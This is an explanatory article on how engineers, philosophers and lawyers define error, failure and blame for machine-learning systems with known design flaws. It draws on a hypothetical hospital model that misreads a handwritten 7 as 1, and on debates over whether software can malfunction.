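# Known design flaws and the definition of error in machine-learning systems

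## What it means for an output to be wrong, a system to fail and someone to be to blame

Machine-learning systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than hand-written rules. They all give some wrong answers, and their makers often know in advance which kinds to expect. A known design flaw is a property that the makers know leads to wrong answers, whether they built it in or left it in. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what this knowledge changes. Some hold that a system has made no error if its behaviour follows from its design. Others think the design explains the error but that it is still an error.

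In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a machine-learning model to turn handwritten prescriptions into typed orders. The model's maker knows that the model misreads one style of handwritten 7 as a 1. A doctor who writes in that style prescribes 7 mg of a drug, and the typed order comes out as 1 mg. When the hospital complains, the maker replies that the model did what it was designed to do.

The maker could be answering whether the output was incorrect, whether the system failed or whether anyone is answerable. An output is incorrect when it is wrong by the standard of the task, whatever caused it. The task here was to copy the dose, and the doctor wrote 7 but the order shows 1, so the output is incorrect regardless of the maker's reply. A system fails when it doesn't deliver what it should. The reply may have some force here, because people can disagree about whether this model should copy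 every dose correctly, copy nearly every dose correctly or produce whatever its training leads to. Answerability concerns people and organisations, such as the company that sold the model, the hospital that bought it and perhaps a pharmacist who could have queried the order.

Whether an output is incorrect, whether the system has failed and whether someone is to blame are questions that can have different answers. If a cosmic ray corrupts the memory of a well-made machine, the output may be incorrect and the system may fail with nobody to blame. If the hospital's contract allows one misread dose in ten thousand, a single misreading is incorrect, but the system has arguably delivered what it should. A maker who skips all testing has been negligent, even if luck gives the system a perfect record.

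On some views, these questions cannot be separated. People who measure error against the design must know whether the software departed from it before they can call the 1 an error, so they have to judge the system before the output. People who measure failure against what the public may expect have already partly decided who must answer for it, because such an expectation is normally a claim on whoever sold the product.

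### How a trained model comes to misread a 7

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group of mainly aviation, rail and car engineers, gives as one of the two main differences between conventional programs and machine-learning components that instructions determine what the former do, whereas data mostly determines what the latter do. The usual method for a task like transcription is supervised learning. The makers collect examples that each pair an input, here an image of a handwritten digit, with the answer they want, the digit it stands for. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Another function, the loss, measures how far the model's answers are from the wanted ones across the training examples. The training objective is to lower the loss, and an algorithm does this by changing the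 parameters step by step, without anyone writing a rule for telling a 7 from a 1.

A flaw like the one in the hospital's model can easily survive this process. If one training image in a thousand shows the doctor's style of 7, a model that misreads only those images is still 99.9 percent accurate. If the loss is an average over all the images, correcting those errors lowers it very little.

Delseny and colleagues describe three gaps that training can leave, which learning theorists also call "errors". Approximation error is the distance between the ideal function, which would read every digit correctly, and the closest function that this type of model can represent. Estimation error is the distance between that closest function and the best one that the training data can lead to, since the data is only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. Optimization error is the distance between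 that best function and the one the algorithm finds, which may be good only in comparison with similar functions. Having too few sevens of one style in the training data would mainly increase estimation error. All three errors are properties of the whole function, so they help to explain why a maker expects some misreadings, but they can't be used to judge a particular one.

Engineers would normally reach that verdict by checking a system's behaviour against a specification, a statement of what the system must do. But learned systems often do jobs that are hard to specify. Delseny and colleagues give the example of pedestrian detection. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes the omission, but "person" then needs a definition, and the dictionary's definition, "human", hardly helps a system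 whose input is an image. Any definition outside mathematics has this problem, but it matters more here because the concept in the specification is so far removed from the data the system receives.

They conclude that engineers must treat the training dataset as part of the specification, and that in some cases data may be the only way to specify the function. The dataset must then be correct and complete, like any other specification, and it may also have to represent the environment in which the system will work. The maker can argue that the dataset contained hardly any sevens in the doctor's style, so the specification barely covered them. The hospital can answer that this made the specification incomplete, and that the maker compiled the dataset.

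The ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or grade a model. Alan Dix's glossary for *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms* lists human labelling, sensor data and simulation as its sources. Any of these can be wrong. If the people who labelled the training images had recorded every 7 written in the doctor's style as a 1, the model's output would match the ground truth but still be incorrect, because the doctor prescribed 7 mg.

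### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how to build computing systems that people can justifiably trust, has its own terms for what happened in the hospital. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) arranges them in a causal chain. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. The resulting error may then spread through the system, and it causes a failure if it reaches the service that users receive.

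In the hospital's case, the fault can be defined as the shortage of sevens in the training set, together with the parameters that training produced from it. The fault lies dormant while the model reads other digits, and the doctor's 7 activates it. The error is an internal state in which the model scores 1 above 7. The failure occurs when "1 mg" appears in the typed order. Because no warning accompanies it, Avižienis and colleagues would class it as an unsignalled failure.

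One system's failure can be a fault in another system that relies on it. The hospital's ordering system relies on the model, so for that system the model's failure is an external fault, which puts an error into the patient's record. If a pharmacist or an automatic dose check catches the error, the model has failed but the ordering system has not. Whether "the system" failed therefore depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

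In this vocabulary, "error" means a bad internal state, which may disappear without anyone noticing. Most people use the word for the wrong result itself, and the disputes about machine learning concern this ordinary meaning.

The engineers' definitions help the maker less than one might expect. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is intended to do, not against its written specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was at fault. People may recognise this only afterwards, from the consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

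A fault is still a fault when its makers know about it. Microprocessor manufacturers, for example, keep discovering faults after production has begun and publish them in lists of "errata". The taxonomy also has a class of deliberate faults without malice, which generally come from trade-offs made to preserve performance, make the system easier to use or save money. A company that left the misread 7 alone because retraining cost too much made a trade-off of this kind, but the class covers bad decisions, and the company may insist that its decision was a good one. It may also say that it only ever intended the model to read most digits, and the definition of function does not settle whose intentions count.

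Avižienis and colleagues use a separate term, dependability failure, for when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. By this definition, the misread prescription can be a failure while the model remains dependable. Customers and suppliers have to agree on what is acceptable, and they sometimes revise it. The first limit for a planned American air traffic control system allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. One minute of outage in a year would have exceeded the first limit but not the second.

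### Justification, excuse and exemption

A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She may well not deserve blame. People in her position offer various pleas, and what they concede depends on the plea.

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), distinguished justifications from excuses with the example of a dropped tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that dropping the tray was bad. "There was a wasp" is an excuse, because the speaker admits that it was bad but denies being fully responsible. Austin warned that few excuses clear a person completely. Someone who breaks a dish may have no better excuse than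 clumsiness, which is itself a criticism.

A small child who drops a tray does not need an excuse. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished "He didn't know", which is a reason to drop our resentment of one injury, from "He's only a child", which is a reason to stop seeing the person as someone we can resent in the ordinary way. Philosophers now call the child's position an exemption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gary Watson with the terms "excuse" and "exemption".

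Lawyers draw similar distinctions. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner imagines three answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" The first person says he was protecting himself, the second that he lost his temper after an afternoon of provocation, and the third that he had taken a new medicine and did not know what he was doing. Gardner calls the third answer a denial of responsibility and distinguishes it from an excuse, though some commentators treat it as one. A person who pleads an excuse still claims to have reacted reasonably, while a person who denies responsibility gives up that claim. This is why someone who has killed an abusive partner may prefer to plead provocation even when pleading mental illness would be more likely to avoid a murder conviction.

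None of these pleas denies the deed, and the maker's reply to the hospital might be any of them or none. It is a justification if the maker means that selling the model was right because hospitals do better with it than with human typists. It is an excuse if the maker means that training always leaves some gap of this kind and that nobody could have closed this one. An excuse concedes that something went wrong, so the maker cannot consistently offer one and also claim that nothing did. Exemption suits the model better than the company, which consists of competent adults. The hospital can retrain or replace the model but has no reason to resent it. If the maker means that nothing went wrong at all, it is disputing the charge itself, and the disagreement is again about what counts as an error.

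In another of Austin's examples, a man sets out to shoot his own donkey. In one version, he aims, fires and finds that he has killed his neighbour's. In the other, the animals move as he fires, and he hits his neighbour's donkey instead. Most people would call the first a mistake and the second an accident. The misread 7 is more like the mistake, since nothing disturbed the process and it still produced the wrong digit. A power surge that turned a correctly read 7 into a 1 would be more like the accident. The maker's argument that the model did what its design makes it do therefore rules out an accident but not a mistake.

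Whether an undisturbed process can end in error depends on the standard used to judge error, and there are four main views. The first judges software against its design, so software that does what its makers built it to do has not malfunctioned. This view is related to Alan Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. The second considers the rate of accuracy, so a single wrong prediction is not a defect in a learned model whose overall record is good enough. The third appeals to purpose, and holds that the hospital's model is for copying doses and went wrong when it copied one incorrectly. Some supporters of this view rely on philosophical theories of what gives a thing its function. The fourth, which belongs to product liability law, judges failure against what the public is entitled to expect of such a product.

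## The view that software doing what it was built to do has not malfunctioned

In a 1950 article, Alan Turing argued that the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confuses two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the machine's output. A machine that repeatedly printed "0 = 1" would make errors of conclusion even if every part of it worked. Turing also expected errors of conclusion from any machine that generalised from observed cases, as scientists do, because that method sometimes leads to wrong results.

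People who say that machines cannot err usually mean errors of functioning. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, quotes Turing's remark that abstract machines are "by definition" incapable of these errors, since a machine that exists only in mathematics has no parts that could break. Software seems similar. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014), a conference paper announcement, describes the theory that software does not wear out, so a program that works should keep working for as long as the hardware does. On this theory, any bug that appears later must have been in the design or implementation from the start.

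Later philosophers kept Turing's first category but changed his second, errors of conclusion. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes these errors as failures in a program's design. Turing's definition depended only on whether the output was true, so the hospital's typed order for 1 mg counts as an error of conclusion because the doctor prescribed 7 mg. An error of design depends on whether somebody made a mistake in creating the program, so anyone who uses this category has to look at how programs are made before deciding whether there was an error.

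### Where errors enter a program

Supporters of this view describe a program at several levels of abstraction, each with its own vocabulary and standard of correctness. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, use the example of a short program that calculates factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). The top level is the intention to find factorials. The specification requires the program to return the factorial of any integer it receives. The algorithm is the method: return 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiply the input by the factorial of the number below it. The code expresses this method in a programming language, and the hardware runs the code.

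Each level sets the standard for the one below. The algorithm must fulfil the intention, the code must follow the algorithm, and the hardware must execute the code. Buda and colleagues explain that, on this account, a program is correct only if all the levels match. If the algorithm adds where it should multiply, the program returns 11 for an input of 4. The code may express that algorithm and the hardware may execute it perfectly, but the algorithm does not meet the specification.

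Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero used these levels to classify errors as mistakes, failures, slips and operational malfunctions. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek 2017), an essay written as a classroom discussion, gives examples of the first two. A mistake is an error in thinking through what the program must do. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. One of the pupils in the essay calls this a mistake because nobody had expected the software to be running in 2000.

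In this taxonomy, a "failure" is a flaw in the program, not an event. It means that someone implemented a sound idea badly. In August 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital reused an old software switch for a new routine and installed the new version on all but one of its servers. When the firm turned the switch on, the remaining server ran outdated code and sent millions of wrong trades, and the firm lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes.

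Slips are typing errors and other small lapses in the code, most of which programming tools catch before the program runs. Operational malfunctions are hardware breakdowns, such as a cooling fan that stops and lets the processor overheat. Only these breakdowns are errors of functioning in Turing's sense. People make all the other errors, usually before the program has run.

The categories can be hard to tell apart. Another of Petricek's pupils thinks the specification of the banks' date software was probably right and that programmers encoded the years carelessly, which would make the same bug a "failure". Choosing between the two classifications requires knowing what the specification was, and many programs have no complete one.

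### Why no copy of a program can be worse than the others

Floridi and colleagues begin their argument by dividing physical objects into types and tokens. A model of windscreen wiper is a type, and the wiper on a particular car is a token of it. A token dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked wiper dysfunctions because it leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun may miss often without dysfunctioning, as long as it hits as often as other guns of the same type.

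An object can also do its job but have a harmful side effect, which Floridi and colleagues call a misfunction. One kind of film camera took good pictures but could overheat and burn its user. A token misfunctions if normal tokens of its type lack the side effect, and a type misfunctions if comparable types with the same function lack it. One model of oven, for example, scorched kitchen floors because its makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield.

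Floridi and colleagues do not call pollution from petrol cars a misfunction, even though carmakers know about it. They considered a test based on whether a side effect was foreseen, but chose one based on whether it was avoidable. A side effect is a misfunction if a comparable product could avoid it without extraordinary effort, so a manufacturer's knowledge of the side effect does not settle whether the product misfunctions. They expect that people may come to see pollution as a misfunction as clean vehicles become widely available at similar prices.

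A software type is the compiled program, and a token is one copy of it, such as the Skype file on a particular computer. All the copies contain the same instructions, so on working hardware none can be less reliable or effective than the rest. Floridi and colleagues therefore conclude that no copy can dysfunction. If a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, they are inclined to attribute the result to the hardware. If a faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) garbles a correct program, they attribute the result to the compiler. The compiler is also software, so its fault is a flaw in its own design.

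The same comparison rules out misfunctioning copies. A copy misfunctions only if it has a side effect that normal copies lack, but a side effect caused by a design flaw is present in every copy.

A program can also be judged as a type, rather than as an individual copy. Floridi and colleagues imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever someone types in English, then switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text to the right. Every copy of Word restarts in this way, so none is worse than any other. Suppose a rival program, OpenOffice Writer, handles the same steps without restarting. If we treat both programs as members of a wider type with a shared specification, Word misfunctions by that specification. If Word were the only word processor, we could still compare it with a possible program that met the specification without restarting.

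Floridi and colleagues accept this in their abstract as a limited sense in which software can misfunction. After working through the example, however, they write that "in a strict sense, it seems impossible for software to malfunction". They doubt that even the comparison with a rival program shows a genuine misfunction, because one can always trace the problem to the design or the specification.

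The conclusion depends largely on comparing a copy with its type, since a copy can hardly fall short of a type that includes the flaw. In another example from Floridi and colleagues, a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. They judge the finished program as an adding program, so in their view it does not malfunction when it receives 3 and 4 and returns 7. They do not deny that a user who wanted 12 has received the wrong answer. Earlier in the paper, they say that an artefact functions correctly if it does what it was designed to do in accordance with the intended specification, which here called for multiplication.

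Floridi and colleagues argue that if a badly designed model of ballpoint pen writes poorly on most paper, the individual pens do not dysfunction, since they write as well as one can expect of that model. But Floridi and colleagues are also reluctant to say that the pens function properly, because "properly" implies approval that the pens do not deserve.

### Dewhurst's denial that computers miscompute

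Philosophers use the term miscomputation for cases where a physical system performs a computation wrongly. Gualtiero Piccinini, who has developed a leading theory of physical computation, thinks any such theory must explain how this can happen. In *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014), a reply to Fresco and Primiero, Dewhurst argued that a programmer's error is not a miscomputation by the machine, but he made an exception for hardware malfunctions. He dropped that exception in 2020 and now thinks that physical systems never miscompute.

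Dewhurst works with Piccinini's theory, which holds that a computer is a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to a rule. Because the machine does not understand the rule and has no access to its designer's intentions, Dewhurst infers that the rule it follows must be the one built into its physical structure. On this view, a machine running a program with a bug is following its rule correctly, and the mistake is the programmer's.

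Dewhurst divides hardware malfunctions into those that stop the computation and those that change it. A computer that has caught fire is no longer computing, so it cannot be computing wrongly. The harder case is a component that keeps working but gives different outputs. For example, a logic gate might add two input voltages and switch on if the total passes a threshold. If each input is either 0 or 1 volt and the threshold is 1.5, the gate switches on only when both inputs are at 1 volt, which makes it an AND gate. If damage lowers the threshold to 0.5, one input at 1 volt is enough, and the gate becomes an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned but maintains that it now computes OR without error.

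One difficulty is that no machine could break a rule of this kind, because whatever a machine does, its structure at that moment made it do so. A machine's computing correctly in Dewhurst's sense is therefore no evidence that its answer was right or that it was working properly.

Dewhurst would probably not object, as he does not want to ban the word "miscomputation" from ordinary use. He grants that people usually apply it when a system does not do what it is supposed to do, but he wants them to be more precise about the cause, since a programming error and a broken gate need different repairs. Some rival theories hold that computing involves representing something, and he concedes that a machine which misrepresented the world might miscompute on those theories. The "1" in the typed order does misrepresent the doctor's dose. Even so, Dewhurst thinks supporters of these theories should not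 count design errors as miscomputations, and he would presumably attribute the misread 7 to the design.

### How much a designer controls

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, argue that the case against software malfunctions rests on two assumptions. The first, complete control, is that software engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the program they write. The second, self-containedness, is that a program is a closed unit. They reject both because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and because many other people and programs take part in creating and running it. They conclude that a digital product can perform badly even if the hardware works and nobody has made a design error.

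A bug in the online game EVE Online has become a test case, which Floridi and colleagues used to illustrate a flaw that every copy of a program shares. Thorsteinsson (2007), the director of the game's software group, described it in detail in *About the boot.ini issue*. On 5 December 2007, his company released a graphics upgrade that had to replace a file called boot.ini in the game's folder. The installation script named that folder and then gave a command to delete "boot.ini". Its programmers assumed that the command would apply to that folder. But the command needed the file's full location, and without it deleted boot.ini from the root of the drive, where Windows kept a start-up file of the same name. Some computers would not start again until somebody repaired the file.

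The case supports Floridi and colleagues in that no hardware broke and the company fixed the problem by rewriting the script. But identical copies of the upgrade had different effects. Windows could recover by itself if it was on the first partition of the drive, as it was on most of the company's computers. Thorsteinsson installed the upgrade on his own machine that evening, restarted it and noticed nothing wrong. Floridi and colleagues write that several thousand computers failed to start. Thorsteinsson reports that fewer than 215 affected users had contacted the company about the problem, though others may have solved it without asking for help.

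Whether a copy disabled a computer therefore depended partly on conditions outside the program, which counts against self-containedness. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the upgrade deleted the wrong file in every case and that only the consequences differed. This is reasonable, but it requires them to describe the malfunction as the deletion of a file, and they describe it as computers not starting up.

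It is also hard to say who made the design error. The game's file had shared its name with the Windows file since 2001. The company had switched to a new installer late in development to reduce the download from about 866 megabytes to 584. The installer's documentation was misleading about file locations. The developers had worked evenings and weekends for weeks and had too little time for testing. Windows also did not protect its start-up file.

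Buda and colleagues report that de Haas and Houkes ultimately blame the Windows engineers for not refusing the deletion. They object that this only transfers responsibility to other software engineers. The objection seems fair, since leaving a vital file unprotected is also a design error, so the example does not show software going wrong without one. It does give some support to a more modest claim that de Haas (2025) makes in *Can’t software malfunction?*, a short summary of the paper. He thinks there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have anticipated it. Thorsteinsson did give a clear answer in this case, refusing to blame Microsoft and writing that his own developers should have been more careful because Windows did not protect the file.

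### When the training data supplies the error

In the EVE Online case, investigators could point to the lines of code that deleted the file, but a learned model may have no such lines. Petricek's pupils discuss an incident from January 2016, when Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also translated the name of the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". The system had picked up language that some Ukrainians used after Moscow annexed Crimea.

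A pupil named Tau, who believes in mathematical proofs of correctness, denies that this was a real error, because the system followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Another pupil, Alpha, answers that this would be true only if the specification had been to run a learning algorithm on text from the Ukrainian internet, which he doubts. A third suggests that the specification must have been to translate well and accurately, which Tau dismisses as a marketing slogan.

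The teacher then asks what Google did to fix the problem. A pupil called Beta reasons that if its engineers removed the offending text, the training data was merely an unsuitable input, and the program contained neither a mistake nor a "failure". If they changed the algorithm, the program contained a mistake. A classmate finds it strange that the nature of an error should depend on how somebody later repaired it. This is a good objection, because Google could have chosen either repair after the same wrong translation, and might have chosen on cost alone.

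Beta's reasoning depends on whether training data counts as part of the program or as input. Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" when a sound program gives a bad answer because it received bad data. If the training text counts as input, the phrase applies to Google Translate, and the program is not at fault. But users of a translation service supply only the sentences they want translated. The company collects the training text, or builds the system that collects it, before anyone uses the service.

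Treating the data as part of the specification, as Delseny and colleagues recommend for learned systems, creates a different problem. A model that reproduces a pattern in its data can then be said to meet its specification, however bad the pattern is, unless one can also criticise the data. Beta similarly concludes that the training data needs its own specification.

Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no proper specification at the top level, because its function comes out of the training process. They therefore assess the model together with its training data and the program that trained it, and treat flaws in the data or the program as design errors in the whole system. They can then trace "Mordor" to a design error even if nobody at Google decided that Russia should be called that, because the company trained the system on text in which people used the name. "Design" here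 covers much more than it did in the factorial program.

### Whether "it was built that way" is an excuse

These philosophers still hold that there is an error, but they attribute it to the people who made or used the machine rather than to the machine. Floridi and colleagues write that most so-called software malfunctions are design errors for which only the designer is responsible. Dewhurst lists designers, manufacturers, programmers and users as the people who may have made the error.

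Some engineers find this view useful for preventing accidents. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a blog post on safety engineering, defines a failure as an event in which a component stops doing what its designers built it to do. A worn fan blade that snaps has failed, but software does not wear out, so any flaws found in it have been there since its release. The post applies this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing three of them. An operator who typed quickly could reproducibly set off a high-power beam. Nothing in the software had broken, even though nobody wanted the machine to do this.

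The Therac-25 failed by the broader definition of Avižienis and colleagues, but the narrower one is useful because it helps engineers notice dangers that a spare part would not remove. A backup database helps when a disk breaks, but if a command makes the database fill its disk with logs, the backup may receive the same command and fill its disk too. The hospital would have a similar problem if it checked each typed order with a second copy of its model, which would misread the doctor's 7 in the same way. A pharmacist or a differently trained model would be a better check.

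A software maker that says its program "did what it was built to do" comes closer to admitting fault than to excusing it, because the claim rules out broken hardware and leaves the design as the likely cause. When every copy of a program is identical, the company cannot blame one defective copy, as a carmaker can sometimes blame one bad part from a good production line. De Haas and Houkes note that the view gives software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the creators of other artefacts have.

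A maker could defend itself better with its critics' argument that no technique can find every fault. If that is true, a company may be able to show that it took reasonable care and still missed one. The maker of the hospital's model cannot use this defence, because it already knew that the model misread that style of 7.

The maker's reply also relies on an ambiguity in the word "designed", which can refer to how the code and hardware operate or to what the company intended. The company designed a training process that produced a model that reads certain sevens as ones. The code and hardware ran as designed, but the company did not intend these misreadings, since it meant to sell a product that copies prescriptions.

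On the view of Floridi and colleagues, the hospital's copy of the model did not malfunction, because the hardware worked and every other copy would have read the doctor's 7 as a 1. The order for 1 mg is still incorrect, and it results from a design error by the maker, which trained the model on too few sevens of that style and sold it without correcting the gap. Floridi and colleagues also say that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, one could call that model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. Similarly, if other transcription models read such sevens reliably, the hospital could call this one dysfunctional compared with them.

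## The view that one wrong prediction is not a defect in a learned model

Many engineers think the only sensible way to judge a single learned model is by how often it is right, because every such model gets some inputs wrong. On this view, one wrong prediction is no more a defect in the model than one miss is a defect in a dart gun, and the model is defective only if it is wrong too often. Customers usually compare transcription models in the same way, by how often each one is right.

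### Fitting a problem instead of meeting a specification

Kästner, Kang and Apel, in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, compare learned models with ordinary software components. An ordinary component has a specification that determines whether its output for a given input is right or wrong. If the component gives correct answers for 98 percent of inputs, engineers say that it has a bug, not that it is 98 percent correct.

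On this view, a learned model has no specification that defines the correct output for each input. People may disagree about the correct output for a particular input, and even where they agree, nobody expects a model to be right about every input. Engineers therefore ask whether a model fits the problem they want to solve, and usually answer by measuring its accuracy.

Kästner and colleagues' main example is a system that uses three models to write captions for photographs. A detector predicts which of 1,000 common objects are in the picture, a language model writes 500 plausible sentences about them, and a ranker picks the best sentence. Given a photograph of a baby-shower cake made of nappies, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector reported a blender, though with low confidence. The language model described the blender as "sitting", a description that shows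 little common sense. The ranker chose this sentence despite the detector's low score for the blender. All three models performed imperfectly and none compensated for the others' mistakes, so Kästner and colleagues see no clear way to divide responsibility for the wrong caption among them.

They still call the caption poor. Without specifications it is hard to say which component is defective, but anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the caption is wrong. The example supports the claim that a wrong output need not indicate a defective model, but not the stronger claim that there was no error.

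Kästner and colleagues add that weak specifications are an old problem. Telephone engineers, for example, developed call forwarding and call waiting separately, and the two features then competed to handle the same call on a busy line. Designers can plan for such conflicts. In some self-driving cars, several components suggest a speed and the system picks the lowest. The maker of a transcription system could expect some misread doses and have the system hold back any order far below the usual dose. A model may therefore be accurate enough for its problem and still be part of a badly designed system.

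### Errors that no rule could avoid

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, explains why some wrong predictions are unavoidable. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from height alone. If 60 percent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, the best guess for anyone of that height is "male", and it will be wrong 40 percent of the time. No rule that uses only height can do better.

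Theorists call the rule that always picks the most likely answer the Bayes classifier. Its error rate is the Bayes error, the lowest rate that any rule could reach with the given inputs. A trained model normally does worse, and its error rate, R, has three parts:

R(trained model) = [R(trained model) − R(best model of its type)] + [R(best model of its type) − R(Bayes classifier)] + R(Bayes classifier)

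The first bracket is the estimation error, the second is the approximation error, and the last term is the Bayes error. Delseny and colleagues measured approximation error against a function that reads every digit correctly, but this formula measures it against the best rule the inputs allow. Estimation error here also includes what they call optimization error.

More training data lowers the estimation error. A more flexible type of model lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because it can also fit chance patterns in the data. Neither change affects the Bayes error. For this reason, *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) recommends judging a model by its excess risk, which is its error minus the Bayes error.

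Suppose a factory wants to predict which machine parts will break within a year, and it knows only their age and load. Of 100 parts with the same age and load, 30 will break. A model that answers "will not break" for all of them is wrong 30 times. A model that answers "will break" for all of them is wrong 70 times. A model that answers "will break" for 30 parts at random will, on average, miss 21 of the parts that break and raise 21 false alarms, for 42 wrong answers. The best model therefore answers "will not break" every time, and its makers can say in advance that it will be wrong 30 times in 100.

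When one of these parts breaks, the model's prediction was wrong, but this does not make the model defective. If the makers changed its prediction for parts of this age and load, the model would be wrong more often. An ordinary bug is different, because a programmer can normally correct one wrong output without making others wrong.

This is a good argument, but makers can rarely show that a particular error was unavoidable. In practice, nobody can calculate the Bayes error, because it depends on unknown probabilities. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe an artificial case with known probabilities. For every input, the answer is +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, so the Bayes error is 10 percent. The nearest neighbour method copies the answer of the most similar training example. It is wrong when it copies a −1 and the answer is +1, or the reverse, so its error rate is about 0.1 × 0.9 +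 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent.

This rate stays the same no matter how much data the method gets. A company that sold such a model might sincerely believe that 18 percent was the lowest error rate possible, since more data had not helped. But if the method took a majority vote among the 100 most similar examples, its error rate would fall almost to 10 percent.

### Inputs that somebody chose

Even the Bayes error is unavoidable only for a given set of inputs. Suppose the factory fits a vibration sensor to each of its 100 parts. Of the 32 parts that vibrate, 28 later break. Of the other 68, only 2 break. The best rule is now to predict "will break" only for the parts that vibrate. This rule is wrong about the 4 that vibrate but survive and the 2 that break without vibrating. The Bayes error has fallen from 30 percent to 6 percent, although the parts are the same.

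Specialists call uncertainty "aleatoric" if it comes from chance and "epistemic" if it comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that this distinction depends on how the problem is set up, since an extra input can remove uncertainty that seemed to be due to chance. However, a model with more inputs generally needs more training data. An extra input can also make some cases harder to predict. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, a sale looks almost impossible until one learns that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse, which brings the probability closer to 50%.

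Researchers also disagree about what "irreducible" means. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language models, some apply the word to any uncertainty that would remain for the chosen type of model even with unlimited data. Others apply it only to uncertainty that no model could remove, because the inputs lack the necessary information. A company using the wider meaning could call an error irreducible even if a different type of model would have avoided it.

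In the hospital's case, if a pharmacist can read the doctor's 7 from the same image, the image contains enough information and the misreading is not part of the Bayes error. The maker has a better argument if the mark is ambiguous. If nine in ten such marks are meant as 1s, the best rule for the image alone would read the mark as a 1 and misread this doctor every time. But the maker chose to give the model only the image. If the model also received the doctor's name or the drug's usual dose, the best rule might read the same mark as a 7.

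The maker also chose to have the model answer every time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a system can often refuse or delay a decision. A transcription model, for example, could pass a doubtful digit to a person. A model can also give a probability. If it gives a part a 30 percent chance of breaking and the part breaks, its output was not false. Many wrong answers are unavoidable only if the model has to answer. This condition also matters for the lower bounds that theorists have derived on hallucination by language models.

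### Errors of design, prediction and justification

Buda and colleagues agree that a learned system can function correctly and still give incorrect outputs. They imagine a system that classifies faces by gendered features and labels a man with feminine features as female. In their view, the system has done what it was built to do, but the label is wrong. They think the older classification of software errors cannot describe such cases, so they add errors of prediction and errors of justification to errors of design.

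In a learned system, design errors include flaws in the training data. They can be inconsistencies, such as a loss function that does not suit the model's final layer, or omissions, such as a missing setting or the shortage of sevens in the hospital model's data.

A prediction error is any mismatch between a model's output and the ground truth. Buda and colleagues still call these mismatches errors, although they consider them inevitable, partly because of the Bayes error and partly because a model only approximates the pattern it is supposed to learn. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all classification algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible dataset. The theorem is weaker support, because most possible datasets contain no pattern that anybody wants to learn, and it does not imply that a model must misclassify a particular style of 7.

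An error of justification occurs when a model gives an answer for a bad reason, even if the answer is right. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from dogs, using pictures in which the wolves often stood in snow. They applied LIME, a technique for finding which parts of an input influenced the output, and found that the classifier relied on the background, so it could identify a wolf correctly for a reason unrelated to the animal.

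Anyone who judges models by accuracy alone could miss this flaw. If the wolves in the test pictures also stand in snow, the classifier may score very well, but it could easily fail on wolves in a summer field. An accuracy rate describes how a model did on a particular set of inputs, so people who want to use the model elsewhere also need some idea of why it was right.

Mistakes in the ground truth also distort accuracy rates. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that people who label emails as spam by hand sometimes make mistakes. Suppose labellers record 10 sevens as ones in a test set of 1,000 digits. A model that reads every digit correctly scores 99 percent, while a model that repeats the labellers' mistakes scores 100 percent. Under Buda and colleagues' definition, the first model has made ten prediction errors, although the mistakes are in the ground truth.

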